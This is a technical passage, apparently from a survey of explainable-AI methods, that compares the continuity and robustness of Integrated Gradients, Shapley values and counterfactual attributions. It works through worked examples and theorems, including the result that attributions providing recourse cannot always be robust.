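The Shapley value and IG are both complete and linear, but they can respond very differently to a small change. So far, continuity has meant continuity in the input for a fixed model. An attribution method is continuous in the model if, for a fixed input, $\phi(g,x)$ approaches $\phi(f,x)$ as the model $g$ approaches $f$. A method can have one property without the other. Users who compare similar cases want continuity in the input, but any continuity that the axioms behind these methods require is continuity in the model.

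### How close two models are

Whether an attribution method is continuous in the model depends on how one measures the distance between two models. The outputs of $0.01\sin(100(x_1-x_2))$ never exceed 0.01 in absolute value, so they are close to those of a model that always returns 0. But on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ the two features are equal, so the partial derivatives are 1 and $-1$ at every point. IG with baseline $(0,0)$ therefore gives $(1,-1)$ at $(1,1)$. Dividing the amplitude by ten and multiplying the frequency by ten brings the outputs closer to 0 but leaves this attribution unchanged. The Shapley value with the same baseline is about $(-0.005,0.005)$, and it shrinks with the outputs.

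IG is continuous under a stricter measure of the distance between models, based on their slopes. If the slopes of two models in feature $i$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ along the line from baseline to input, their IG attributions for that feature differ by at most $\varepsilon|x_i-x_i'|$.

| Distance between two models | IG | Shapley value, fixed baseline or interventional | Shapley value, conditional |
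|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in slopes | continuous | continuous | continuous |
| Largest difference in outputs over all inputs | not continuous | continuous | continuous |
| Average squared difference in outputs over the data | not continuous | not continuous in general | continuous, on average over the data |

### Whether the axioms assume continuity

Shapley's axioms for dividing a payoff do not mention continuity, but they lead to a formula that is linear in the $2^d$ values $v(S)$ and therefore continuous in them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists seven axioms for attributing a model's output, and none of them concerns continuity either.

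IG comes from cost sharing, a branch of economics that asks how to divide a joint cost among people who demand different amounts of different goods. The cost function corresponds to the model, the demands to the features, and zero demand to the baseline. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, adapt this theory to attribution. Its central objects are path methods, which move from the baseline to the input along a path $\gamma$ and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes:

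$$\phi_i(f,x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt .$$

By a known theorem, any cost-sharing method that is additive and charges nothing for goods that do not affect the cost is a path method or an average of several path methods.

In 1999 Friedman and Moulin identified further axioms that single out particular methods. Scale invariance means that a feature's units do not affect the attributions. Combined with a rule that shares the cost of interchangeable goods in proportion to demand, it leaves only the straight-path method, which is IG and which economists call the Aumann–Shapley method. Combined with demand monotonicity, scale invariance leaves only averages over paths that move one feature at a time. If the method also treats all features alike, every such path gets equal weight, and the result is the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

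Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. IG violates this, and its attributions can drop discontinuously. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and $x_2=3$, raising $x_1$ from 2.99 to 3.01 cuts its IG attribution from 2.99 to 0. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 1.495 to 1.5.

These systems have no continuity axiom, but continuity in the model follows from a condition on signs. Cost shares cannot be negative when the cost never falls as demand grows. The corresponding axiom for attribution is non-decreasing positivity. It states that if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input, no attribution is negative. Suppose that every feature is at or above its baseline value and that the slopes of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The function

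$$h(z)=f(z)-g(z)+\varepsilon\sum_j z_j$$

then never falls, so its attributions are at least 0. By linearity, completeness and the rule that unused features get nothing, this means

$$\phi_i(f,x)-\phi_i(g,x)+\varepsilon(x_i-x_i')\;\ge\;0 .$$

Exchanging $f$ and $g$ gives the opposite inequality, so the two attributions differ by at most $\varepsilon(x_i-x_i')$. So any method with these properties is continuous in the model when the distance between models is measured by their slopes. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) also use positivity, rather than assuming continuity, to take the limit in their proof about path methods. They found counterexamples to earlier claims that IG is the only method satisfying certain axioms.

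### From polynomials to neural networks

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired those claims in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Three of their axiom systems use positivity or a related monotonicity condition. The fourth assumes continuity directly and starts from a rule for products of powers. IG divides the value of such a product in proportion to the exponents, so for $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ it gives $(2/3,1/3)$. The Shapley value gives $(1/2,1/2)$, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive. Linearity extends the rule to all polynomials.

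To go beyond polynomials, they require the attributions of a model's Taylor polynomials at the baseline to converge to the attribution of the model itself as the degree increases. They impose this on all analytic functions, the functions that equal their Taylor series near each point, and state that the Taylor polynomials converge throughout the input region, which is not true of every analytic function. For example, the Taylor polynomials of $1/(1+x^2)$ at baseline 0 take the values 1, $-3$, 13 and $-51$ at $x=2$, and they keep growing in size. Their IG attributions therefore diverge, while the IG attribution of the model there is $-0.8$, so IG itself violates the axiom as printed.

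The axiom works if it covers only models whose Taylor series converges on the whole region. Softplus units, the smooth replacements for ReLUs, often fail this condition, because the series of a softplus with sharpness $\beta$, centred at its bend, converges only within a distance of $\pi/\beta$. It is better to require that attributions converge whenever a sequence of models converges in both outputs and slopes. Polynomials can approximate any model with continuous slopes in this way, so the rule for products of powers then implies that the attribution of every such model is IG.

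ReLU networks have kinks, so they need a further step. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace each ReLU with a softplus and let its parameter $\beta$ grow. They prove that the IG attributions of the smooth networks converge to those of the ReLU network if almost all of the line from baseline to input avoids a certain zero-volume set that contains the kinks.

The condition is necessary, as $\max(x_1,x_2)$ shows with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The straight path between them lies entirely on the kink $x_1=x_2$, where the partial derivatives do not exist, so IG is undefined. Writing the maximum as $\max(0,x_1-x_2)+x_2$ and smoothing the ReLU gives attributions of $(1/2,1/2)$ for every $\beta$. But the models $\max(x_1,x_2+1/n)$ also approach the maximum as $n$ grows, and IG gives each of them $(0,1)$. No attribution for the maximum at $(1,1)$ can therefore be the limit of both sequences.

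### The Shapley value of a Lipschitz model

The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is continuous in the input whenever the model is. Each attribution is an average of differences $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, so it changes by at most twice the largest change in the value function. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$, changing the input from $x$ to $y$ changes the value function by at most $L\|x-y\|$, so each attribution has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2L$. According to Lin and colleagues, Khan and colleagues had already proved guarantees of this kind for the case where absent features are set to zero.

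Averaging over the feature orders more carefully lowers the constant to $\sqrt2\,L$. When the input moves from $x$ to $y$, the model inputs used to compute $v(S)$ and $v(S\cup\{i\})$ also move. Each feature other than $i$ belongs to $S$ in half of the orders, so it contributes half of its squared change to the mean squared movement of each model input. Feature $i$ contributes its full squared change, but only to the movement of the input for $v(S\cup\{i\})$. The two mean squared movements therefore add up to $\|x-y\|^2$, and the mean movements add up to at most $\sqrt2\,\|x-y\|$. Averaging over baselines drawn independently of the input does not change either bound.

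### Where IG jumps

For $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, two inputs on either side of the diagonal have almost opposite IG attributions.

| Input | Slopes | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.01,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(1.01,0)$ | $(0.51,0.50)$ |
| $(1,1)$ | undefined | undefined | $(0.50,0.50)$ |
| $(1,1.01)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1.01)$ | $(0.50,0.51)$ |
| $(100,1)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(100,0)$ | $(99.5,0.5)$ |

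At $(1.01,1)$, $x_1$ is the larger feature all along the line from the baseline, so IG gives it all the credit. At $(1,1.01)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_2$ for the same reason. Dividing each IG entry by its feature's value gives the local slope, and IG jumps because the slopes jump. The Shapley value changes smoothly, but at $(1.01,1)$ it credits $x_2$ with 0.50, even though lowering $x_2$ or raising it by less than 0.01 has no effect on the output.

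Near the diagonal, any continuous attribution must make some error of this kind. The two gradients are $\sqrt2$ apart, so by the two-input bound a continuous attribution must be at least 0.71 away from one of them. The Shapley value at $(1,1)$ is 0.71 away from both, which is the smallest error a continuous attribution can guarantee here. At $(100,1)$, $x_2$ gets half a unit of credit even though it would have to rise by 99 before it affected the output. This credit comes from the comparison with the baseline, where setting $x_2$ alone to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Continuity does not require it.

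Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn use a similar function, $|x_1-x_2|$, to show that IG can jump. The function's output is 0.01 at both $(1.01,1)$ and $(1,1.01)$, but its IG attribution is $(1.01,-1)$ at the first input and $(-1,1.01)$ at the second. The Shapley value at the first input is $(0.01,0)$. It is stable, but a user who takes it as a guide to small changes would think that neither feature has much effect, when both have slopes of size 1.

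The difference comes from the paths. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) describes the Shapley value as an average over all $d!$ paths that move one feature at a time. With two features, the paths from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ follow the edges of the square and touch the diagonal only at its ends. IG's path runs along the diagonal, so shifting the input slightly puts the whole path on one side of the kink or the other.

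Sun and Sundararajan connect the Shapley value to IG by dividing each feature's move into smaller steps and averaging over all orders of taking them. As the steps shrink, most of these staircase paths stay close to the straight line, and the attribution approaches IG if the model is regular enough. For the maximum function at $(2,1)$, $x_2$ gets 0.5 with one step per feature, 0.33 with two, and 0 in the limit. For any finite number of steps $k$, the attribution is continuous and each entry has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2kL$, so increasing $k$ trades the stability of the Shapley value for the local accuracy of IG.

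Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every baseline and input exactly when the model is a sum of terms that are each either a function of one feature or a product in which no feature repeats, such as $x_1x_2x_3$.

### When IG is continuous

IG is therefore continuous only under conditions on the model and the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove that IG has a finite Lipschitz constant if the model's gradient has one. An explicit bound follows from writing an IG entry as the feature's distance from its baseline value times the average slope along the line. Suppose the slope never exceeds $G$ in size, the gradient changes at a rate of at most $H$, and the feature stays within $D$ of its baseline value. The Lipschitz constant of its attribution is then at most

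$$G+\tfrac12HD .$$

The first term comes from the change in distance and the second from the change in average slope. The factor $\tfrac12$ appears because the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line moves only $\alpha$ times as far as the input. For a softplus version of the maximum, $H$ grows in proportion to $\beta$, so the guarantee weakens as the smoothed model approaches the original.

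Plain continuity holds under weaker conditions. If the slopes are bounded and the part of the line from the baseline to $x$ that lies on kinks has zero length, then almost every point on the line is inside a region where the slopes are continuous. A small change in the input then hardly changes the slopes at these points or their average. The line can cross any finite number of kinks without causing a jump. In a ReLU network the kinks are flat pieces, so a line from the baseline can run along one only if the baseline lies in the same plane as that piece.

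This is common in networks without biases, where the plane of every kink passes through the zero baseline. IG then equals the gradient times the input, and it jumps at nearly every kink that involves more than one feature. IG is therefore discontinuous for the bias-free image classifiers that Hesse and colleagues trained so that IG would take little compute.

Moving the baseline off the kink restores continuity, but the attribution may still change very quickly. With baseline $(0,0.1)$, the IG attribution of the maximum is $(0,0.9)$ at $(1,1)$ and about $(0.09,0.82)$ at $(1.01,1)$. Near the diagonal, the first entry changes at a rate of 10, and with a baseline ten times closer to the kink, the rate would be 100. Averaging IG over baselines $(0,b)$, with $b$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, also gives a continuous attribution, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

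### Models that jump

The bound of $2L$ does not apply to decision trees, whose outputs jump. For example, suppose a tree returns 1 when both features exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With baseline $(0,0)$, its Shapley value is $(1/2,1/2)$ at $(0.51,1)$ and $(0,0)$ at $(0.49,1)$. Averaging over many baselines does not remove this jump, because it comes from the input crossing the split. Any complete attribution must jump here because the output does.

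IG fails differently on trees. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) point out that IG cannot be applied to trees because a tree's output is flat wherever its gradient exists. Their extension, GIG, still follows the straight line but assigns each jump in output to the feature whose split the line crosses. If the line passes through a corner where several splits meet, GIG divides the jump among the features using Shapley values computed from the outputs around the corner.

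GIG restores completeness, but its attributions can jump even where the tree's output is constant. The tree returns 1 at $(1,0.9)$, $(0.9,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the Shapley value is $(1/2,1/2)$ at all three. At $(1,0.9)$ the line crosses the split on $x_2$ last, which is when the output rises, so GIG's attribution is $(0,1)$. At $(0.9,1)$ it is $(1,0)$, and at $(1,1)$ the line goes through the corner and each feature gets $1/2$. This is the same conflict as with the maximum, in a type of model that lenders use.

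### Conditional value functions that jump

Under the conditional rule, attributions can jump even when the model is linear. Suppose $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1, and $x_2$ is either 1 or $-1$ and has the same sign as $x_1$ with probability 0.9. The model returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. Its expected output is 0.8 when $x_1$ is positive and $-0.8$ when $x_1$ is negative. The conditional Shapley value is therefore $(0.4,0.6)$ at $(0.01,1)$ but $(-0.4,1.4)$ at $(-0.01,1)$. The attributions jump because the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1$ jumps at $x_1=0$, even though the model is continuous.

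Estimating the conditional averages from data can also create jumps. Sundararajan and Najmi study the most direct estimate, which averages the outputs of all training examples that share the known feature values. If each of the input's feature values is unique in the data, only the input itself matches any one of them. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution.

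For a model that returns $x_1$ and a large dataset in which $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common, the estimated attribution at $(1,1)$ is $(0.5,0)$. If a measurement error turns the input into $(1.001,1.001)$, and no other example has these values, the attribution becomes about $(0.25,0.25)$, so $x_2$ gets half of the credit even though the model doesn't use it.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model uses only three of the features, but a tiny amount of noise in the data gives all ten the same attribution. Counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as equal reduces this sensitivity. However, the two tolerances give different attributions, and the data cannot be used to tell which is right.

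### Explaining the model or the data

Although conditional Shapley values can jump when the input changes, they are more stable than interventional ones when the model changes. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, treat an explanation method as an operator that turns a model into a set of attributions, one vector for each input $X$ drawn from the data. They call the interventional rule "marginal". For the conditional Shapley value they prove that

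$$\mathbb E\,\|\phi(f,X)-\phi(g,X)\|^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big].$$

If two models give nearly the same outputs on the data, their conditional attributions are therefore nearly the same on average.

To see why, suppose we reveal the features of a random input one at a time. Each new feature changes the expected value of $f(X)-g(X)$, and these changes are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of $f(X)-g(X)$. The Shapley value of $f-g$ averages each feature's changes over all orders, and by linearity it equals the difference between the two models' attributions. Averaging cannot increase the mean square. The guarantee holds only on average over inputs, so one applicant's explanation can still change a great deal if the models disagree about unusual applicants.

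Interventional attributions have no such guarantee when features depend on one another, because they use outputs for combinations of features that are rare or absent in the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 elsewhere. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each fall within their side of the box 10 per cent of the time, but both do so together only once in a million cases. The model is then almost indistinguishable from one that always returns 0. By their formula, the mean square of each feature's interventional attribution is about 500 times that of the model's output, and this ratio grows without limit as the combination becomes rarer. If the combination never occurs, the model's outputs on the data no longer determine the attributions, so the operator is not well defined on the data.

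Their analysis does show that the interventional rule is continuous under another measure of distance between models. This measure averages the squared difference between two models' outputs over both real inputs and artificial ones that combine some features from one case with the remaining features from another. Two models that are close in this sense have similar interventional attributions, but ordinary training only brings models close on real inputs.

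A linear example shows each rule's trade-offs. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two measurements of the same quantity, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each measurement has an independent error of about 0.01. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=10(x_1-x_2)$, and its outputs on the data typically have magnitude about 0.14. At $(1,1.01)$ the output is $-0.1$, and the attributions are as follows.

| Attribution at $(1,1.01)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
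|---|---|---|
| Slopes of the model | 10 | $-10$ |
| Interventional Shapley value | 10 | $-10.1$ |
| Conditional Shapley value | $-0.05$ | $-0.05$ |

The interventional values correctly describe how the model computes its output, but they are about a hundred times as large as the output. A slightly different model that ignores both measurements would perform almost as well and have interventional attributions of 0. The conditional values would hardly differ between the two models, but they give both measurements the same sign even though the original model responds to them in opposite directions.

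Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore tie the choice of rule to the purpose. Conditional values suit someone who wants to learn about the data. They prove that if the quantity the model predicts equals $f(X)$ plus independent noise, the conditional explanation of the model is also the conditional explanation of that quantity. Interventional values suit someone who has to explain the model itself, such as a US lender who must tell a rejected applicant which factors lowered the score, or an auditor looking for a forbidden feature.

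Conditional values are also hard to compute, because the number of combinations to condition on grows exponentially with the number of features. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose grouping features that depend on one another and giving each group a single attribution. If the groups are independent, the interventional and conditional rules agree, so the interventional attributions also become continuous with respect to differences on the data. In the example, the group of two measurements gets the whole output of $-0.1$. This attribution is stable and correct, but it no longer shows that the model subtracts one measurement from the other.

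Ward and colleagues recommend the straight path instead, since it usually stays closer to the data than paths that change one feature at a time. In their experiments with varying amounts of missing data, interventional Shapley values were less consistent than attributions from the straight path. Ward and colleagues work at Zest AI, which developed GIG, a method that uses the straight path. The straight path would not help with $10(x_1-x_2)$, because every path gives the same attributions for a linear model.

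### SHAP scores on Lipschitz models

A model that changes slowly has stable Shapley values, but those values can still mislead, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva argue in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024). Earlier work by Marques-Silva and others constructed classifiers for which SHAP assigns more importance to irrelevant features than to relevant ones. Critics could dismiss these examples as artificial, partly because the examples treat class labels as numbers. The 2024 paper finds the same problem in regression models with a finite Lipschitz constant, and even in models that are differentiable any number of times.

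Their test of relevance is logical. They look for minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. The following model, which is simpler than theirs, fails this test:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+(1-x_1)(4x_2-2).$$

Both features lie between 0 and 1, and the four corners are equally likely in the data. At $(1,1)$ the output is 1, and it stays 1 for every value of $x_2$ as long as $x_1=1$, so $x_1$ alone guarantees the output and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The slopes at $(1,1)$ are consistent with this, at $-1$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

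SHAP gives the opposite answer. The average output is 0.5. If $x_1$ is fixed first, at 1, the average rises to 1, so $x_1$ contributes 0.5. If $x_2$ is fixed first, the average rises to 1.5, and fixing $x_1$ then lowers it to 1, so $x_1$ contributes $-0.5$. These contributions average to 0, which is the SHAP value of $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets the entire difference of 0.5 between the output and the average. The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional rules give the same values.

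The model's Lipschitz constant is 5. Dividing the model's output by 5 lowers the constant to 1 and divides the SHAP values by 5, so the SHAP value of $x_1$ is still 0. Limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts how fast SHAP values can change between two inputs, but it cannot stop them from ranking the features wrongly at both.

Whether the ranking is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. SHAP compares the output with the average output, and learning that $x_2=1$ raises the expected output by 1 when $x_1$ is unknown. But a score of 0 for $x_1$ is misleading to someone who wants to know which features determined the prediction, given all the feature values.

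## Why continuous attributions cannot always show a way to change the outcome

A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change to get accepted. Researchers call such a change recourse. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for almost any way of measuring what the applicant gains, there is a continuous model on which every attribution method either gives attributions that jump as the input changes or, for some applicant, fails to point to a change that works. The theorem assumes neither completeness nor linearity, and the only robustness it requires is continuity.

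### Recourse sensitivity

A utility function $u_f(x,y)$ gives the benefit to a user of changing their features from $x$ to $y$, and the user is satisfied if this benefit is at least $\tau$. One user may want a final score $f(y)$ above a threshold, another a gain $f(y)-f(x)$ of a certain size, and a third a certain ratio $f(y)/f(x)$. Users also have limits. They can move their features by a total distance of at most $\delta$, their reach, and a constraint set $C(x)$ can rule out some changes, such as altering one's age or changing several features at once. The inputs a user can reach, and those among them that satisfy the user, are

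$$A(x)=\{y\in C(x):\|y-x\|\le\delta\},\qquad T(x)=\{y\in A(x):u_f(x,y)\ge\tau\}.$$

An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

$$\phi(f,x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

The definition is lenient because the attribution can point in any direction that works, and can be anything if no direction works. It can be the zero vector only if staying at $x$ already satisfies the user or if no change would.

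This condition is easy to meet if the attribution need not be continuous. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that satisfies the user, and the step from $x$ to that input is an attribution that always meets the condition.

### Two ways up a parabola

Fokkema and colleagues explain their proof with the one-feature model $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and has a reach of 2. Moving left by the full distance changes the output by

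$$(x-2)^2-x^2=4-4x,$$

which is at least 1 when $x\le0.75$. Smaller steps to the left work for fewer users. By symmetry, moving right works when $x\ge-0.75$.

Every user can therefore get what they want, but users above 0.75 must move right and users below $-0.75$ must move left. A recourse-sensitive attribution is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If it is also continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. But a user there can gain 1 by moving and gains nothing by staying, so a recourse-sensitive attribution cannot be zero at that point.

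| Method | Attribution at $x$ | Continuous | Inputs where it fails to give recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | $2x$ | yes | 0 |
| IG and Shapley value, baseline 0 | $x^2$ | yes | 0 and everything below $-0.75$ |
| Constant | 1 | yes | everything below $-0.75$ |
| Nearest counterfactual | about 0.99 at 0.01, about $-0.99$ at $-0.01$ | no, jumps at 0 | none |

The gradient here matches the slope exactly and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so fidelity to the slope doesn't conflict with robustness. It still fails the user at 0, who is considering a move of up to 2, because the slope there is zero. IG fails for many more inputs, because its attribution to the feature is positive on both sides of the baseline. Fokkema and colleagues show the same failure of IG with the bell-shaped model $e^{-x^2}$ and a user who wants a lower output. They treat IG as continuous by design, which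 is true for these smooth models but not in general.

The gradient $2x$ is zero only at $x=0$, but users near 0 get very small numbers, which they may not notice or trust. If an attribution has Lipschitz constant $L$ and users ignore numbers smaller than $m$ in magnitude, then no one within $m/L$ of the zero gets usable advice. For $2x$ and $m=0.1$, this affects inputs within 0.05 of 0.

### The general theorem

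The full theorem requires only three mild conditions. The utility must depend on $x$ and $y$ only through the outputs $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. There must be two output values $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that a change from $z_1$ to $z_2$ satisfies the user but staying at $z_1$ does not. The input space must contain a line segment that is longer than the reach and along which users can move freely under the constraints.

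To prove it, Fokkema and colleagues build a model shaped like a valley. With a reach of 1, the output is $z_1$ on a flat floor from $-0.75$ to $0.75$, changes steadily over the next 0.125 on each side, and is $z_2$ beyond that. A user at 0.25 or further right on the floor can't reach $z_2$ by moving left, so the attribution there must be positive. At $-0.25$ and further left it must be negative. Between these points every user can reach $z_2$ on at least one side, and the attribution still has to pass through zero. (If the segment is only slightly longer than the reach, the walls of the valley have to stand closer together.)

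The example extends to more features if the same valley runs along one of them and the model ignores the rest. The extra features don't help, because an attribution that points only along ignored features gives no recourse.

The condition on the segment excludes features that can only increase, such as years of education. On the parabola, a user who can only move right has recourse if they start at $-0.75$ or above, and the constant attribution 1 is correct for all such users. The conflict arises only when there are two options that move the user in different directions.

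### A disc with a rejected centre

With two features, take $f(x)=\|x\|-1$ and suppose the lender accepts applicants with $f(x)\ge0$. Rejected applicants lie inside the unit circle, and their shortest path to acceptance is directly away from the centre. The counterfactual attribution is therefore $(0.99,0)$ at $(0.01,0)$ and $(-0.99,0)$ at $(-0.01,0)$. Its limit is different for each direction of approach to the centre, so no value at the centre makes it continuous.

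This shows only that one method is discontinuous. Fokkema and colleagues explain in an appendix that whether every method must be discontinuous depends on the reach.

| Reach | Is there a continuous attribution that gives recourse? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | yes | nobody at the centre can get out, so the attribution can be zero there |
| From 1 to just below 2 | no | everyone can get out at the centre, but near the edge some directions fail |
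| Above 2 | yes | any direction leads out, so the advice can be "left" for everyone |

In the middle case, for example with a reach of 1.5, applicants at a distance of 0.9 from the centre who move straight through it end up at most 0.6 beyond it, still inside the circle. Their attribution can therefore never point at the centre. Going once around this ring of applicants, the outward direction makes one full turn, and an attribution that is never exactly opposite to it must also make one full turn. As the ring shrinks towards the centre, the number of turns can't change unless the attribution is zero somewhere. But on a tiny ring, a continuous, non-zero attribution hardly changes direction, so it makes no turns. The attribution must therefore be zero for some rejected applicant who could have got out of the circle.

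Increasing the reach removes the conflict on the disc but worsens it on the parabola, where the stretch on which both directions change the outcome gets wider.

### Profile pictures

Fokkema and colleagues also tested common attribution methods on a small image task. They made 53 greyscale pictures of a person against a background, all from one icon. The model squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts a picture if the result is at least 5961, a difference of about 77. They chose this threshold to reproduce their own labels exactly. The owner of a rejected picture can get it accepted by making either the person or the background lighter or darker.

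For one rejected picture, the gradient and one version of LIME showed a change that would raise the contrast. For another, each method gave every pixel the same value. This value was 0 for the gradient, SmoothGrad, IG and the automatic version of LIME, a very small negative number for SHAP, and a large positive number for a version of LIME with hand-drawn image regions. Lightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast, so none of these maps helps the user.

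The model is a parabola in the brightness difference, and a picture with almost no contrast sits at the bottom, so the failure is the one at 0 in the earlier table. The paper equates IG with the gradient here. This omits IG's multiplication by each pixel's brightness, which affects the sizes of the attributions but not their signs. The test shows that the problem can affect widely used methods on a simple model, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in trained models.

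### Why one vector is not enough

An attribution that changes continuously between two directions that each change the outcome must pass through mixtures of them, and following a mixture can fail to change it. Suppose a lender accepts anyone whose income score or savings score reaches 1, so $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and applicants can move their scores a Euclidean distance of at most 1.2. An applicant at $(0,-0.5)$ can raise only income far enough, so the first entry of the attribution must be larger, while for an applicant at $(-0.5,0)$ the second must be larger. If the attribution is continuous, its two entries must therefore be equal somewhere on the path between these points through $(0,0)$. Following the attribution there raises each score by at most 0.85, which leaves both below 1, so the lender still rejects the applicant.

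In this model a higher score never hurts, so the conflict does not depend on a feature whose effect changes direction. A reach of 1.5 removes the conflict along this route, because partial increases in both scores are then enough to change the outcome.

Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature added. The examples support the claim that such models can have the problem, but the number of applicants affected depends on where they fall in the feature space.

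If the attribution were allowed to be zero when several directions work, the gradient would count as giving recourse on the parabola. But a user who received a zero could not tell whether every move would help, no move would help, or no move was needed. Allowing zeros everywhere would be worse, because an attribution that is always zero would then count as giving recourse.

Another response is to keep the counterfactuals and accept the jumps. Erdős showed in 1945 that, for a fixed set of accepted inputs, the points with more than one nearest accepted input have measure zero, so a randomly placed user is almost never at one. Fokkema and colleagues reply that the jump affects everyone nearby, since each of them can find a similar person who gets very different advice. In extreme cases, every user is close to a jump.

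The reply is right about the comparison between users, but the jump does little harm to their options. If two users are a distance $h$ apart, then by the triangle inequality the second user's counterfactual is at most $2h$ farther from the first user than the first user's own. On the disc, the applicant at $(0.01,0)$ has to move 0.99 to follow their own advice and 1.01 to follow their neighbour's. They can fairly complain that the advice is arbitrary, but not that it is bad. For recourse, Fokkema and colleagues themselves would give up continuity before they gave up advice that works.

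Arbitrary advice can still be unfair. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) cites work by Slack and colleagues, which found that some unstable counterfactual methods can be manipulated to offer better options to particular groups.

### Models on which both are possible

The simplest positive result is for a user who wants to get into a fixed set of accepted inputs. If the model is continuous and this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each input $x$ has a unique nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with $x$. The counterfactual attribution is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. By a standard property of convex sets, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

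Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so does the product model $x_1x_2$ with a required score of 1.2, as long as neither feature can be negative. The applicant at $(1,1)$ gets the attribution $(0.095,0.095)$, the shortest step that reaches 1.2. If features can be negative, two large negative values also give a high score, so the accepted set has two separate parts. The counterfactual jumps at $(0,0)$, which is equally far from both parts.

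A more general theorem covers users whose goals depend on their starting input $x$. The set of inputs that would satisfy the user, whether or not the user can reach them, may change with $x$. This set must be closed and must not suddenly grow, shrink or shift as $x$ changes (hemi-continuity). Under these conditions, the nearest-point attribution gives recourse everywhere and is continuous on the inputs that have a single nearest point.

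An attribution can be continuous and still give opposite advice to users with almost identical inputs. In one of the paper's examples, the model is $e^{\|x\|}$, the user wants to double the output, and the input space excludes the origin. The best move is always $\ln2\approx0.69$ directly away from the origin, and this attribution is continuous at every remaining input. Yet it tells users at $(0.001,0)$ and $(-0.001,0)$ to move in opposite directions. The same is true of such pairs however close they are to the origin, so the attribution has no finite Lipschitz constant.

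Both theorems are about counterfactuals, so other attributions can succeed even where the theorems' conditions fail. For example, on $x_1^2+x_2$ with a required gain of 1 and a reach of 2, the gradient $(2x_1,1)$ is continuous and always gives recourse. A convex function lies above its tangents, so moving the full distance along the gradient raises the output by at least twice the gradient's length. That length is never below 1, so the gain is at least 2. At $x_1=0$, where $x_1^2$ has zero slope, users can still raise the output by increasing $x_2$.

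For a single feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact test. Let $L$ and $R$ be the sets of inputs from which moving left or right works, and $O$ the set where the user is already satisfied. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when we can assign each of these inputs to one option that works for it (left, right or stay) under two conditions:

- The inputs assigned to "left" and those assigned to "right" are separated, which means that neither set contains a point that the other comes arbitrarily close to.
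- No input assigned to "left" or "right" has inputs assigned to "stay" arbitrarily close to it.

The conditions are necessary because the sign of any such attribution gives an assignment of this kind. They are sufficient because one can build an attribution that is negative around the first set, positive around the second and zero elsewhere.

On the parabola, the assignment would have to split the whole line into two separated parts, which is impossible. If the reach is only 0.9, moving left gains at least 1 only from points up to about $-0.11$, and moving right only from points above about $0.11$. No move from a point between these values can gain 1, so the two sets are separated and the gradient gives recourse wherever it is possible.

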